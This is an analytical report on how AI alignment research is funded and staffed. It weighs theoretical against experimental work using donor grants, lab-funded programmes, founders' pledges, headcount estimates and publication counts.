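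Theory's share of grant money also understates its share of the researchers donors support, because theorists cost less to fund than experimenters. Suppose a theorist costs a donor $200,000 a year and an experimenter costs $400,000, including computing. If 10% of the research money goes to theory, theorists make up 18% of the people it pays for. Donors who want more theory could therefore get it without giving it close to half of their budget. The difference may be smaller at Resolution, which also plans to buy computing for AI systems that help with theory.

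### Who applies to the small funds

Large funders say little about the applications they reject. The Corrigibility Research Fund, a small fund run by Max Harms, gives a better view of what researchers ask for, although only on one subject. It supports research on corrigibility, which is roughly an AI system's disposition to let people correct it and to help them do so. The subject suits theorists, since researchers still disagree about what the word means.

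Harms (2026), in *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, reports that more than 100 people applied in the first round, for grants that were typically about $25,000. He judged about three-quarters of the applications unpromising. Many applicants proposed testing whether current models could behave incorrigibly, which he thought was easy to show and not very interesting. Almost nobody proposed philosophical work or a mathematical definition of corrigibility, although he considered both promising.

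He made eight awards, worth $132,000 in all. They can be sorted, with some guesswork, from his descriptions in *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1* (2026). Four awards, totalling $78,000, pay mainly for experiments on models, such as a benchmark of corrigible behaviour. Two awards of $20,000 each are mainly for theory. One went to Xuanyi Wang and Shuo Li Liu, who will try to define corrigibility formally and prove that it leads to other desirable behaviour. The other went to Rubi Hudson's research group, which works on getting predictions that cover only the outcomes relevant to a decision, and plans to study incentives for reversible actions next. The remaining $14,000 is for educational games and a pilot study that mixes model tests with reading.

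By this count, Harms gave theory 30% of the money, which seems to be more than its share of the applications, since few applicants had proposed any. The fund still spent most of its money on experiments. If larger donors receive a similar mix of applications, their grants would lean towards experiments even if the donors had no preference.

Harms gave $3,000 to Ben Saudek, an undergraduate who had written conceptual essays on corrigibility, to train a model. Harms hoped the experiment wouldn't distract Saudek from theory, and expected the grant to keep him thinking about corrigibility through the school year. A count of grants by title would list this one under experiments, though Harms made it partly to get more theory.

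The applications are also flawed as evidence. Harms's approach to corrigibility involves making it a model's only goal, which encourages people to train a model and see what happens. He also suspected that AI had written many of the applications, and found that the poor ones tended to list large numbers of test runs in place of ideas. Such proposals would make experimenters seem more plentiful than they are. A grant of around $25,000 may be enough for a short experiment but too little to persuade a mathematician to leave a job.

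Money was scarce at this scale even as Coefficient Giving grew. Harms thought many more applicants deserved funding than he could support. He listed nine of the unfunded proposals for other donors, and judging by their titles, at least seven are about measuring or testing models. More money for this fund would therefore have paid mostly for experiments, unless Harms had recruited theorists.

He did change some proposals by talking to people. Wang and Liu's first application was marginal, and they wrote a much better one after he pushed them to think harder about corrigibility. A grantmaker who knows the theory can therefore slightly increase the supply of theoretical proposals, but this takes staff time, which is the main limit on Coefficient Giving's growth.

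According to Manifund, ILIAD also funds foundational alignment research, including work by people outside universities. The Iliad Project describes itself as a nonprofit for alignment theory and organises conferences, so donors could at least recruit from that community. But ILIAD doesn't publish the size of its grants, so we can't tell how much theory it pays for.

Lightcone Commons, which had published no results by 1 November 2026, may soon provide a more useful comparison. Its 15 evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, the institute that worked on the mathematics of idealised agents, as well as people with quite different views. If the evaluators choose a much larger share of theoretical work than other funders do from similar applicants, that would suggest grantmakers' judgement matters more than Harms's experience implies.

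### Why donors leaned towards experiments

The 2024 grants and the 2025 call leave little doubt that the largest donor openly favoured empirical work. It is less clear how much of this preference was its own and how much came from a field in which most people already ran experiments.

Open Philanthropy's doubts about theoretical research predate today's lab salaries. It had reservations about MIRI's research in 2016, five years before Anthropic opened. By 2025 it had watched theorists work for almost a decade, and it cited the history of conceptual research as a reason for caution. People can disagree with that judgement, but it would be hard to attribute it to competition from labs.

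The 2025 call also affected which applications came in. A researcher who could either study the nature of agency or run experiments would have read that work on agency faced a high bar and that she should pick something else. If few people proposed such work, the funder could not treat that as independent evidence of a shortage, because it had discouraged them. Mathematicians got no such warning about studying inductive biases, which had no dagger, or estimating rare misbehaviour, which had a star. The funder described the call as partly an experiment to learn how much demand there was for funding, and the daggers made that experiment less informative about conceptual clarity and moonshots.

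Still, Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote in a forum comment that when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. He also wrote that a shortage of grantmaking staff had held the programme back too much. He was talking about technical research in general, so his comment doesn't show that theorists in particular were scarce. An evaluator who doubted the value of theory would also have judged fewer theory projects excellent.

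There is some evidence that theorists were looking for money. *GiveWell for AI safety*, a search for organisations that donors could support, found that much of the work was theory. It suggested that experiments relevant to superintelligence need so much computing that they tend to happen at companies. The search covered only groups concerned with superintelligence and found just six seeking donations, most of them with fewer than ten staff. But if the explanation is right, labs leave theory to donors, and a donor who prefers experiments is turning down much of the work available to fund outside the labs.

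Schmidt Sciences, another donor, put about $10 million into AI safety research in 2025 and has drawn a similar conclusion. It argues that companies often have weaker incentives to pay for foundational safety science than for product improvements, especially when the benefits are spread widely or far off. But foundational research can be experimental, so a donor could accept this argument and still fund little theory.

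The people who judge proposals may also tilt grants towards experiments. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its 21 areas were biased towards subjects its evaluators knew. If most people who can assess technical proposals learned the field through experiments, donors will tend to fund experiments even if nobody decides against theory. Labs may have added to this tilt by training and employing so many of the field's experimenters. They may also make it harder for donors to hire good evaluators of any background. This influence would be indirect, and nobody seems to have measured it.

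Mentors connect some philanthropic grants to the labs. In May 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $23.6 million over two years for MATS, according to Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support*, though the wiki marks its record of the grant as having failed a source check. Some MATS mentors work at labs and shape what their fellows study. If a quarter of the money supported fellows with lab mentors (an invented share), donors would be paying about $3 million a year for research on questions that lab staff had helped choose. Open Philanthropy also gave about $1 million to ARENA, which teaches machine-learning engineering for technical alignment jobs, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)*. This training prepares people to run experiments, whether or not they later join a lab.

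*A genealogy of AI safety* finds that interpretability gets about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in recorded grants would predict. Labs employ interpretability researchers, so their payrolls are an obvious explanation. The $1 million is probably an undercount, because grants to organisations such as FAR.AI can pay for interpretability without mentioning it. Even if the true figure is several times higher, much of the topic's growth would still be due to labs and universities.

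The funder's 2026 grants suggest that its reluctance was never absolute. It made its largest AI safety grant to Resolution, led by the established alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving, about a year and a half after warning applicants away from some kinds of conceptual work. It approved Tsimerman's $10 million 12 days after first speaking to him. Both projects had a leader with a strong record, which was one of the funder's conditions for unusual proposals in 2025. The funder may also have changed its mind about theory, partly because AI systems can now help with mathematics.

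Donors' judgement seems to explain much of the tilt toward experiments up to 2025, since Open Philanthropy stated this preference, and its high bar for some conceptual work, before it saw any proposals for the 2025 call. A shortage of applicants probably made the tilt larger. The main limit on using the money now available may be the supply of people like Irving and Tsimerman, whom labs would gladly hire too. Coefficient Giving is also looking for such people inside the labs. It launched Project Tailwind in September 2026 to fund founders of new safety organisations, and thinks many people now at frontier companies could achieve more by starting their own projects.

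## Lab money that reaches outside researchers as grants and donations

Labs also pay for research by people they don't employ. Some of this money comes from company grants, and far more may eventually come from people and charities that own shares in the labs. A university mathematician could therefore work on alignment theory with money that came from a lab, while records list them as the grantee of a government or foundation.

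### Grants from the companies

In December 2023, OpenAI launched its Superalignment Fast Grants to fund outside research on aligning AI much more capable than people. Its suggested topics, such as interpretability and whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, mainly required experiments. One grant of $950,000 went to the University of California, Berkeley, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). It was part of the $7.6 million that OpenAI's nonprofit gave in 2024, the year the company disbanded its Superalignment team.

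The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, set up an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million in October 2023. The fund was mainly for evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), so it also mostly supported empirical work. Manifund reports that the Forum gave most of the money away in 2024 and 2025, has announced no grantees since, and seems to be winding the fund down. The Forum plans to spend the rest on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks, which would rarely suit a theorist.

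Google DeepMind has joined Schmidt Sciences and three other funders in a call for research on multi-agent safety, the study of risks that arise when many AI systems interact. They offered up to $10 million, in grants of up to $1 million over one or two years. Applications closed in August 2026, and the funders had named no winners by 1 November. The subject suits both theoretical and empirical work. Researchers might prove when two bargaining systems will strike a deal that harms a third party, or put hundreds of agents in a simulated market and observe what they do.

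### The Alignment Project

The clearest case of a lab paying for theory is OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched in July 2025. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts the gift at $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, which is a fifth of the fund's £27 million. Anthropic, Microsoft, and several governments and philanthropic donors also contributed, but Anthropic's share isn't public.

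UK AISI listed its research areas roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* reproduces the list, which begins with information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, economic and game theory, probabilistic methods and learning theory. Interpretability and benchmarks come much later. UK AISI deliberately chose areas it thought the safety community underrated, as it explained in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*. Open Philanthropy's call from the same year had 21 areas, only two of them clearly conceptual.

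UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team ability, then invited 101 full proposals and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60 proposals, fewer than one in 13 of the original applications.

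The 800 proposals UK AISI received suggest that a shortage of theorists may not be permanent. Max Harms received almost no philosophical or mathematical proposals for his corrigibility fund, but he offered about $25,000 and was little known outside the field. UK AISI offered up to £1 million and addressed mathematicians and economists in the language of their own disciplines. However, it hasn't said how many of the proposals were theoretical, and many applicants may have known little about alignment.

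UK AISI describes three of the winning projects. In the first, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and their colleagues will apply mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested participants to a desired result. For example, in a sealed auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, nobody gains by lying about what the item is worth to them. Bergemann and Morris hope to find similar rules for AI systems, and will study how a system's behaviour depends on what its designers let it remember or make it forget. The work is conceptual because its results will follow from assumptions about incentives.

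Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, at Stanford, are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Ordinary optimisers produce good models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein helped develop one whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution, so researchers could estimate in advance how likely training is to reach a given kind of solution. The team will test it on larger models, which makes the project both conceptual and empirical.

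The nonprofit LawZero is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The design rests on an argument that a checker with little agency is less likely to deceive people, but the project is closer to empirical work because LawZero has to build the system to find out whether it works. UK AISI picked the three projects to illustrate the range of its awards, so they don't show what share of the £27 million went to theory.

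OpenAI says that its money did not influence the selection process and only allowed UK AISI to fund more of the projects it had already vetted. The timing supports this, since OpenAI's contribution became public in February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, long after UK AISI had published its research areas. Anthropic had been a partner from the start, so the timing doesn't rule out its influence, though nothing suggests that it pushed the fund toward experiments. UK AISI may also hesitate to fund work the labs would dislike if it wants them to contribute again.

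OpenAI says it funds outside research because labs are well placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, but have no comparative advantage in many other kinds of inquiry. It also wants outsiders to do foundational work in case today's main methods stop working as AI improves. A lab that advertises only for experimenters can therefore still value theory.

Paying outsiders for theory is also cheap. In the earlier offset example, a target of 10% conceptual work required about one more theorist elsewhere for every ten new lab researchers. Ten researchers at $1 million a year each cost $10 million, while a theorist might cost $200,000, so a lab could in principle offset its hiring for about 2% of what it pays the new researchers. At that rate, half of OpenAI's $7.5 million would pay for about 19 years of a theorist's time, enough to offset 190 years of a lab researcher's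 work.

That calculation assumes the money brings in people who would not have done alignment theory anyway, and that the lab's recruits came from outside the field. It also ignores university overheads. UK AISI has funded only one round of grants, which gives little assurance to students deciding whether to train in theory. It had planned to reopen applications in summer 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme that year as unlikely, though UK AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

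### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could give far more. It received a 26% stake in the company when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). One thousandth of that would cover all of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution.

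The Foundation has granted very little of this wealth. It gave away about $41 million in 2025, and Observer reports that $40.5 million went to 208 nonprofits through an initiative for community organisations. That left about half a million dollars for everything else, including alignment. In March 2026 the Foundation promised to grant $1 billion over the following year. It had already committed $25 billion to health and AI resilience, but without a time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

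By December 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's Chinese news brief *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. These totals cover all its programmes, the largest of which may be unrelated to alignment.

Alignment falls under the AI resilience programme, which is run by Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he lists its four initial areas as protection against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Under model safety, he includes independent evaluation, public infrastructure for checking models, and advances in "alignment science". Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving technical alignment. He now considers alignment one part of a larger problem, so it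 may get only a modest part of the money.

In June 2026 the programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants. An even split among its four areas would give model safety about $33 million, more than four times OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project. Manifund found that the OpenAI Foundation still hadn't published a list of these grants by 1 November, although the Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), published in October, lists all 163 recipients of a $50 million round for community groups.

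None of the resilience programme's disclosed grants pays for conceptual alignment research, and outsiders have only indirect evidence of what its undisclosed grants support. The Foundation advertised for a programme director in formal methods (using mathematical proof to check that software behaves as intended) but has since removed the advert. It also hired Michael Belinsky, who had led AI safety grantmaking at Schmidt Sciences. Theorists can't find out whether it is interested in their work by sending a proposal, because it has no application route for AI safety.

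Paul Christiano's appointment to the Foundation's board in September 2026 is another weak sign. He founded the Alignment Research Center (Axios, *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, 2026) and helped write the two theoretical papers described at the start, so he could presumably recognise a good theory proposal. But the OpenAI Foundation put him on its safety and security committee, which oversees OpenAI's own practices, and did not indicate that he would influence grants.

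The Foundation also can't be as independent of OpenAI as an ordinary donor could be. Its board governs the company, and almost all its wealth is in the company's shares. If the shares fall by 1%, the Foundation loses about $1.7 billion, more than it planned to grant in a year. This gives it a reason to avoid funding research that might hurt OpenAI's business, such as an investigation of the company's failures. A proof about honest training methods seems unlikely to have that effect.

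### Gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In early 2026 each owned an estimated 1.8% of the company, which investors then valued at $380 billion, so the pledges were worth about $38 billion. At the $2 trillion valuation Anthropic reached when it listed, the pledges would be worth about $200 billion, or somewhat less if new shares have diluted the founders' stakes.

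Other employees have promised shares that may be worth billions more, and Anthropic has said it will match employees' donations. If it matched them one for one (an illustrative rate) and let employees direct the match, someone who gave $1 million in shares could send $2 million to a theory institute, with half the money coming from Anthropic even though it had not chosen the research.

None of the founders' pledges is legally binding, so a founder could delay or give everything to global health. Even a donor who keeps her promise may take years to fund any research. She might first transfer shares to a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which she recommends grants later. She usually gets her tax deduction when she transfers the shares, so she has no financial reason to hurry. A theorist receives none of the money until the donor recommends a grant to his employer.

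| Donor | Pledged or committed | Transferred or held for charity | Granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, to the Alignment Project | $7.5 million | Included in the £27 million fund | UK AISI has awarded the fund's money |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion, no time frame | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | $41 million in 2025, several hundred million in 2026 |
| Anthropic's founders | 80% of their wealth | No public total | No public total |
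| Other Anthropic staff | Possibly billions, plus matching | No public total | No public total |

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put the next wave of money at $40 billion a year and said it depended on two stock market listings. Anthropic has now listed, but most existing shareholders may have to wait until mid-May 2027 to sell. The $40 billion is about 40 times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety and biosecurity work in 2026, and no group of grantmakers is ready to spend it. One grantmaker estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants.

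The field has lost a large new funder before. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charity backed by the founder of a cryptocurrency exchange, greatly increased the money available, then collapsed with the exchange later that year. Some people had already left their jobs to start safety projects and had to compete for the remaining money. Anthropic is a very different company, but a mathematician would still be unwise to give up a university post because of a pledge.

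### Whether lab wealth favours lab-style research

Critics expect people who became rich at a lab to share the lab's view of alignment. They argue that such donors will assume alignment is solvable with enough money and talent, and that studying more capable models is the way to solve it. These donors would then fund technical researchers who work alongside AI companies and neglect people who want governments to stop those companies. A commenter on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, a post about Christiano's appointment, argues that AI companies "heavily captured" AI safety over the past decade. The commenter is writing about researchers' ties to AI companies, but donors who own shares in those companies also have ties to them.

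This criticism is mostly about technical research crowding out political campaigns, and donors who favor technical research could still fund plenty of theory. A bias toward experiments would more likely come from what the donors know. An engineer who has spent four years running experiments at Anthropic can probably judge an interpretability proposal better than a new definition of agency. She may also ask former colleagues for advice, and they will know the same kind of work. Open Philanthropy admitted to a similar bias in its own list of research areas, and that bias didn't depend on its evaluators owning lab shares.

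Others are more hopeful, because individuals can support things that companies and foundations can't. An employee can donate to a political campaign, which a private foundation can't do, and can fund an obscure theorist without justifying the choice to a board. In early 2025 more than half of philanthropic AI safety money came from Good Ventures, through what is now Coefficient Giving. Even a few hundred new donors with varied opinions could make it easier for unpopular research to get funding.

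Some of these donors may have preferred to do theory. The Anthropic researcher in the earlier example could have raised about $386,000 before tax from her vested options on the first day of trading, enough to pay two theorists $193,000 each for a year. If she donated that money, her joining the lab would have removed at most one person from theory and later funded two for a year.

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, yet he prioritizes restrictions on AI in his philanthropy, which shows that owners don't always fund what serves their financial interests. But he was well known for worrying about AI long before he invested, so his giving may not predict what a typical engineer will do with sudden wealth.

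Even donors who strongly prefer experiments could increase the amount of theory. Suppose 1% of the $200 billion in founders' pledges reaches alignment research over ten years, or $200 million a year, and only 5% of that goes to theory. If a theorist again costs $200,000 a year and an experimenter $400,000, the money would fund 50 theorists and 475 experimenters, so nearly 10% of the people funded would be theorists. If theorists already made up 10% of the field, their share would barely change, but there would be 50 more of them, provided that donors could find them.

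Both sides are mostly predicting, because few of the gifts are public. One could compare the choices that donors with and without lab shares make from the same set of applications. Lightcone Commons might eventually make this possible if it publishes each donor's choices. The comparison would be fair only if the donors didn't all follow the same evaluators' advice.

### How funders guard their independence

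Some funders refuse lab money. According to Manifund, the Astralis Foundation, a UK nonprofit that pools gifts from more than a dozen donors, takes nothing from major AI companies or their employees. This rule makes sense for Astralis, which supports AI governance and international cooperation and is considering work on oversight of AI companies. Astralis also makes sure that no single donor dominates. It still expected to reach about $100 million in 2026.

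A theory institute with the same rule would lose more than it gained. It would have to turn away the Anthropic employee who wanted to pay for two theorists, even though a proof is just as useful to other researchers whoever funded it. UK AISI's approach, in which labs contribute but someone else chooses the projects, seems better suited to theory. It works only if the fund can keep running when a lab withdraws, which UK AISI's government backing makes easier.

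Coefficient Giving has a different problem, because it now invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies as well as making grants. Suppose it put $10 million into a company that sells safety tests and also funded campaigners for a law requiring them. If the law passed and Coefficient Giving's stake tripled in value, people could reasonably ask whether it had supported the law for profit. In October 2026 it announced that it and Good Ventures would by default donate the equity from these investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, which would then receive any gain.

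Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. Its rule prevents a financial interest in the companies from influencing its policy funding, but does not affect which research the investments support. The investments will probably favour empirical work whoever ends up with the shares, because companies need something to sell, and alignment theory rarely produces a product.

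## Where alignment researchers work and what they publish

Most people in technical AI safety work outside the frontier labs, and more than 90% of those work for groups that do little or no theory. If the labs had tilted the field toward experiments mainly by employing experimenters, one would expect researchers outside them to do a lot of theory.

### The September 2025 count

The most detailed public headcount is in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* by Stephen McAleese. He searched for organisations that work on technical safety and estimated the size of each from its staff page, LinkedIn and published research. He calls the final numbers intuitive guesses. His corrected total is 604 active full-time equivalent staff at 67 organisations, down from 620 because he had counted one organisation twice. In 2022 he had estimated the total at about 300.

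McAleese's table lists 40 full-time equivalents at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Their total of 90 is 15% of the field. The largest employer in the table is the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50.

Several commenters thought the lab figures were too low. McAleese had based them on the labs' research agendas and output, counting teams that work full-time on safety or interpretability. He accepted that this misses staff who work on safety only some of the time. One commenter believed that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Using 40 instead of 30 would raise the labs' share to only 16%.

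Another commenter noticed that McAleese's estimates for earlier years had risen since his 2022 post, possibly because he kept finding people who had already been in the field. If his 2025 estimate is a similar undercount, the real total could be 50–100% higher. McAleese replied that he had also added organisations to his list and changed how he estimated their past size, which would explain some of the rise.

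He seems to have missed people both at the labs and elsewhere, which would change the labs' share only if the undercount were proportionally larger in one group. He put the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, at 10 FTE, while one of its researchers estimated 18.

OpenAI's figure of 15 looks especially low for a company of its size, but many of its safety staff had recently left. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the staff who once worked on the safety of very advanced AI had left by August 2024.

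### Larger estimates for 2026

The labs don't publish the size of their safety teams. When they declined to give Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson their numbers, she asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to estimate them. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's reprint of her March 2026 column, puts the total at 373 people across OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. The estimate for Anthropic was 119, three times McAleese's figure.

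Much of the difference comes from the definition. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for anyone who might be making AI safe to use. It included people who keep systems secure or protect users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts, and people who report bugs for a reward. Many of them would not count as alignment researchers. Still, three of the labs said the estimates were too low, though none offered a better number, and xAI didn't reply. Anthropic said that 119 "materially understates" how many of its staff work on reducing risks from advanced AI.

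If we replace McAleese's figures for the big labs with Glass.ai's and keep his 5 for Meta, the labs have 378 people, or 42% of a field of 892. But this combines a broad count of lab staff with a narrow count of everyone else. If a broader definition also doubled the number outside the labs, the labs' share would be 27%.

### How many people work on theory

McAleese sorted organisations by topic, so the number of theorists must be inferred from each group's work. Four active groups are clearly conceptual. The Alignment Research Center has 4 FTE. The other three, Dovetail Research (5 people), CORAL (2) and Orthogonal (1), work on agent foundations, the attempt to define ideas such as agency and optimisation precisely.

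Six other entries mix theory with experiments or are hard to classify. Timaeus and Simplex, for example, use mathematics to explain what happens inside neural networks and then test those explanations on real networks.

| Group of researchers | FTE | Share of the 514 FTE outside labs |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center, Dovetail, CORAL, Orthogonal | 12 | 2.3% |
| Timaeus, Simplex, PIBBSS, ACS, Stephen Byrnes, ARIA | 22 | 4.3% |
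| Both groups | 34 | 6.6% |

The upper figure counts everyone at the mixed groups as a theorist, which probably overcounts them, but it leaves out some theorists at organisations that the table lists under other headings. For example, Vincent Conitzer's group has 8 people working on how to align several interacting AI systems, and much of that work may be theory. Counting all 8 would raise the share to 8%.

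The 514 FTE include 78 at MATS, Constellation, Apart Research and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which mostly train or host researchers. Another 100 are at METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, which McAleese lists under evaluations. Even without these 178, the 34 are only 10% of the remaining 336.

A table of organisations can miss theorists whom an organisation funds but who work elsewhere. McAleese lists 1 FTE at ARIA, a British government research agency. But *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reports that ARIA has put £59 million behind work on AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. If a quarter of that went to theorists at £150,000 a year each (both figures are assumptions), it would pay for about 25 theorists for four years. Most of them would probably be at universities and absent from the table.

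The count of theorists could therefore be wrong by a factor of two or more. Theorists would make up half of the researchers outside the labs only if the count were too low by a factor of seven or eight. The table also predates Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution. That grant could change the figures quickly, because hiring 34 theorists would double the upper count.

### How much of the balance lab jobs can explain

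Assuming for simplicity that nobody at the labs does theory, the 34 conceptual researchers make up 5.6% of the whole field. If every lab job disappeared and the people in those jobs left alignment, the conceptual share would rise to 6.6%. That one-percentage-point change is very small if lab jobs are supposed to set the balance between conceptual and empirical work.

The effect is larger if some lab researchers would otherwise have been theorists. The table below shows the conceptual share if a given proportion of the labs' staff did theory elsewhere.

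| Lab researchers who would have done theory | If labs employ 90 | If labs employ 378 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the share today) | 5.6% | 3.8% |
| One in five | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| All of them | 20.5% | 46.2% |

One in five is probably too high, because the labs recruit people who can program and train models, and many of them would otherwise have taken ordinary software jobs or run experiments at a university. But even at that rate, and with Glass.ai's much larger headcount, experiments would still make up almost 88% of the field. Lab employment alone can't explain why there is so little theory.

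The labs could have had a bigger effect only by influencing people they never hired. If one in five of the 90 lab researchers would otherwise have done theory, the field would have lost 18 theorists to lab hiring. McAleese's table has 480 FTE outside the labs who aren't in the conceptual or mixed groups. If one in ten of them had trained in experiments because they expected to find lab jobs, and would otherwise have done theory, the field would have lost 48 theorists, which is more than it has now. So the labs' influence on expectations could easily matter more than their hiring, but a headcount can't show whether anyone changed their plans.

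People may also run experiments because they think experiments work better than theory. The clearest example is MIRI, a donor-supported group that McAleese credits with 10 FTE in agent foundations before it gave up the research in 2024. If those 10 were still at work, the strict count of theorists would be 22 instead of 12. No lab hired the team away. Delaney and colleagues quote MIRI's explanation that it had become "increasingly pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results" in the time available.

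The labs may have affected even that judgement. MIRI worried that time was short, and the labs' rapid progress is one reason for theorists to think so. This pressure comes from the models the labs build, and it would exist even if the labs employed no alignment researchers.

Organisations' founding dates support the same conclusion. About 238 of the 514 FTE outside the labs work at organisations founded since 2023. Of these, only one FTE is at a purely theoretical group, Orthogonal, and 16 are at mixed groups. The largest new employers are the UK's AI Security Institute, which relies on public money; METR, which relies on donations; and the interpretability start-up Goodfire, which relies on investment. Their funders chose to pay for evaluations and interpretability, but they might not have seen a need for either if the labs had not been releasing more capable models every year.

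Headcounts are also a poor measure of how much research each person does. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Code output isn't the same as research output, and outside experimenters can use the same AI tools. But if AI speeds up experiments more than proofs, experimental results will make up a growing share of the total even if the number of theorists stays the same.

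### What the labs spend on alignment staff

Multiplying headcount by average pay gives an estimate of the labs' alignment payroll, though both numbers are uncertain. The table uses McAleese's headcount of 90 and Glass.ai's of 373, with three levels of pay. The lowest, $500,000, is roughly what a typical offer was worth on signing, and $1 million is the earlier guess for an experienced researcher. The highest, $2 million, adds OpenAI's average of $1.5 million in stock to a $500,000 salary.

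| Headcount | At $500,000 each | At $1 million each | At $2 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | $45 million | $90 million | $180 million |
| 373 | $187 million | $373 million | $746 million |

Coefficient Giving, the largest donor, committed $351 million in 2025. If the labs employed 90 alignment researchers, they would have had to pay them an average of $3.9 million each to match that, which is hard to believe for whole teams. If they employed 373, the average would have been about $940,000. Whether the labs' payroll exceeded the donor's budget therefore depends mainly on who counts as an alignment researcher.

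At $1 million per researcher, the labs would have needed 351 researchers to match Coefficient Giving's spending. Glass.ai counted 373 people, but its total includes security staff, as well as fellows, who cost much less. If 40 of the 373 did something other than alignment research, the payroll would fall below Coefficient Giving's total. This suggests that the labs spent less on alignment staff in 2025 than Coefficient Giving spent on its wider programme.

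But the donor's total also covers security and field-building. Assuming half of it paid for technical research, the labs would have needed only about 175 researchers at $1 million each to match it. That number is plausible and falls between the two headcounts. The table also leaves out the labs' spending on computing, which may be large per researcher. The labs may well have spent more than the donor on technical research in 2025.

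The labs have probably since fallen behind Coefficient Giving, which expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. To match that, they would have had to pay 373 people about $2.7 million each. If only half of the $1 billion pays for technical research, matching that half would take 500 lab researchers at $1 million each. Lab teams may have grown that much since March 2026, but nobody outside the companies knows whether they have.

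The payroll estimate can also change with how equity is valued. The hypothetical researcher who joined Anthropic in June 2025 received $3.13 million in salary and one year's vested equity, valued at the first trading price. If all 373 people had received that much, the payroll would be nearly $1.2 billion. This is an extreme case, because most of them don't work at Anthropic.

For $90 million, a lab can employ 90 people at $1 million each, while a nonprofit could employ 225 experimenters at $400,000 each. A foundation with the same budget as the labs would therefore support more than twice as many researchers and have more decisions to make about which topics to study.

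### What companies and universities publish

The field can also be measured by its publications, which show what researchers worked on as well as where. The largest study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compares Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with six American universities. Its researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, searched the titles and abstracts for words related to safety and reliability, and had a language model check the matches, which left 1,178.

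Of these papers, 383 had an author at one of the companies and 795 had one at a university. The researchers divided credit for each paper among its authors, so if two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company gets credit for half a paper. By this measure, safety papers made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'.

The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. A separate keyword search found signs that commercial interests affect which topics get studied. Overall, the universities published more than twice as many generative AI papers as the companies. They published 53 papers on misinformation to the companies' 8, but only 28 to the companies' 24 on accuracy problems such as made-up facts and coding errors. Customers notice accuracy problems, so companies have an obvious reason to study them.

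None of the study's eight categories is for theory, so a proof about how training shapes a model's goals might be counted under alignment or interpretability, along with the experiments. The study would also have missed many conceptual papers, because the researchers collected only papers whose title or abstract mentioned terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". A paper on the mathematics of idealised agents, for example, might mention none of them.

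The study calls the companies' work "theoretical" because they examine models in isolation instead of watching how people use them. The word could also mislead a reader, since most of that work consists of experiments on trained models and is therefore empirical in the sense used here.

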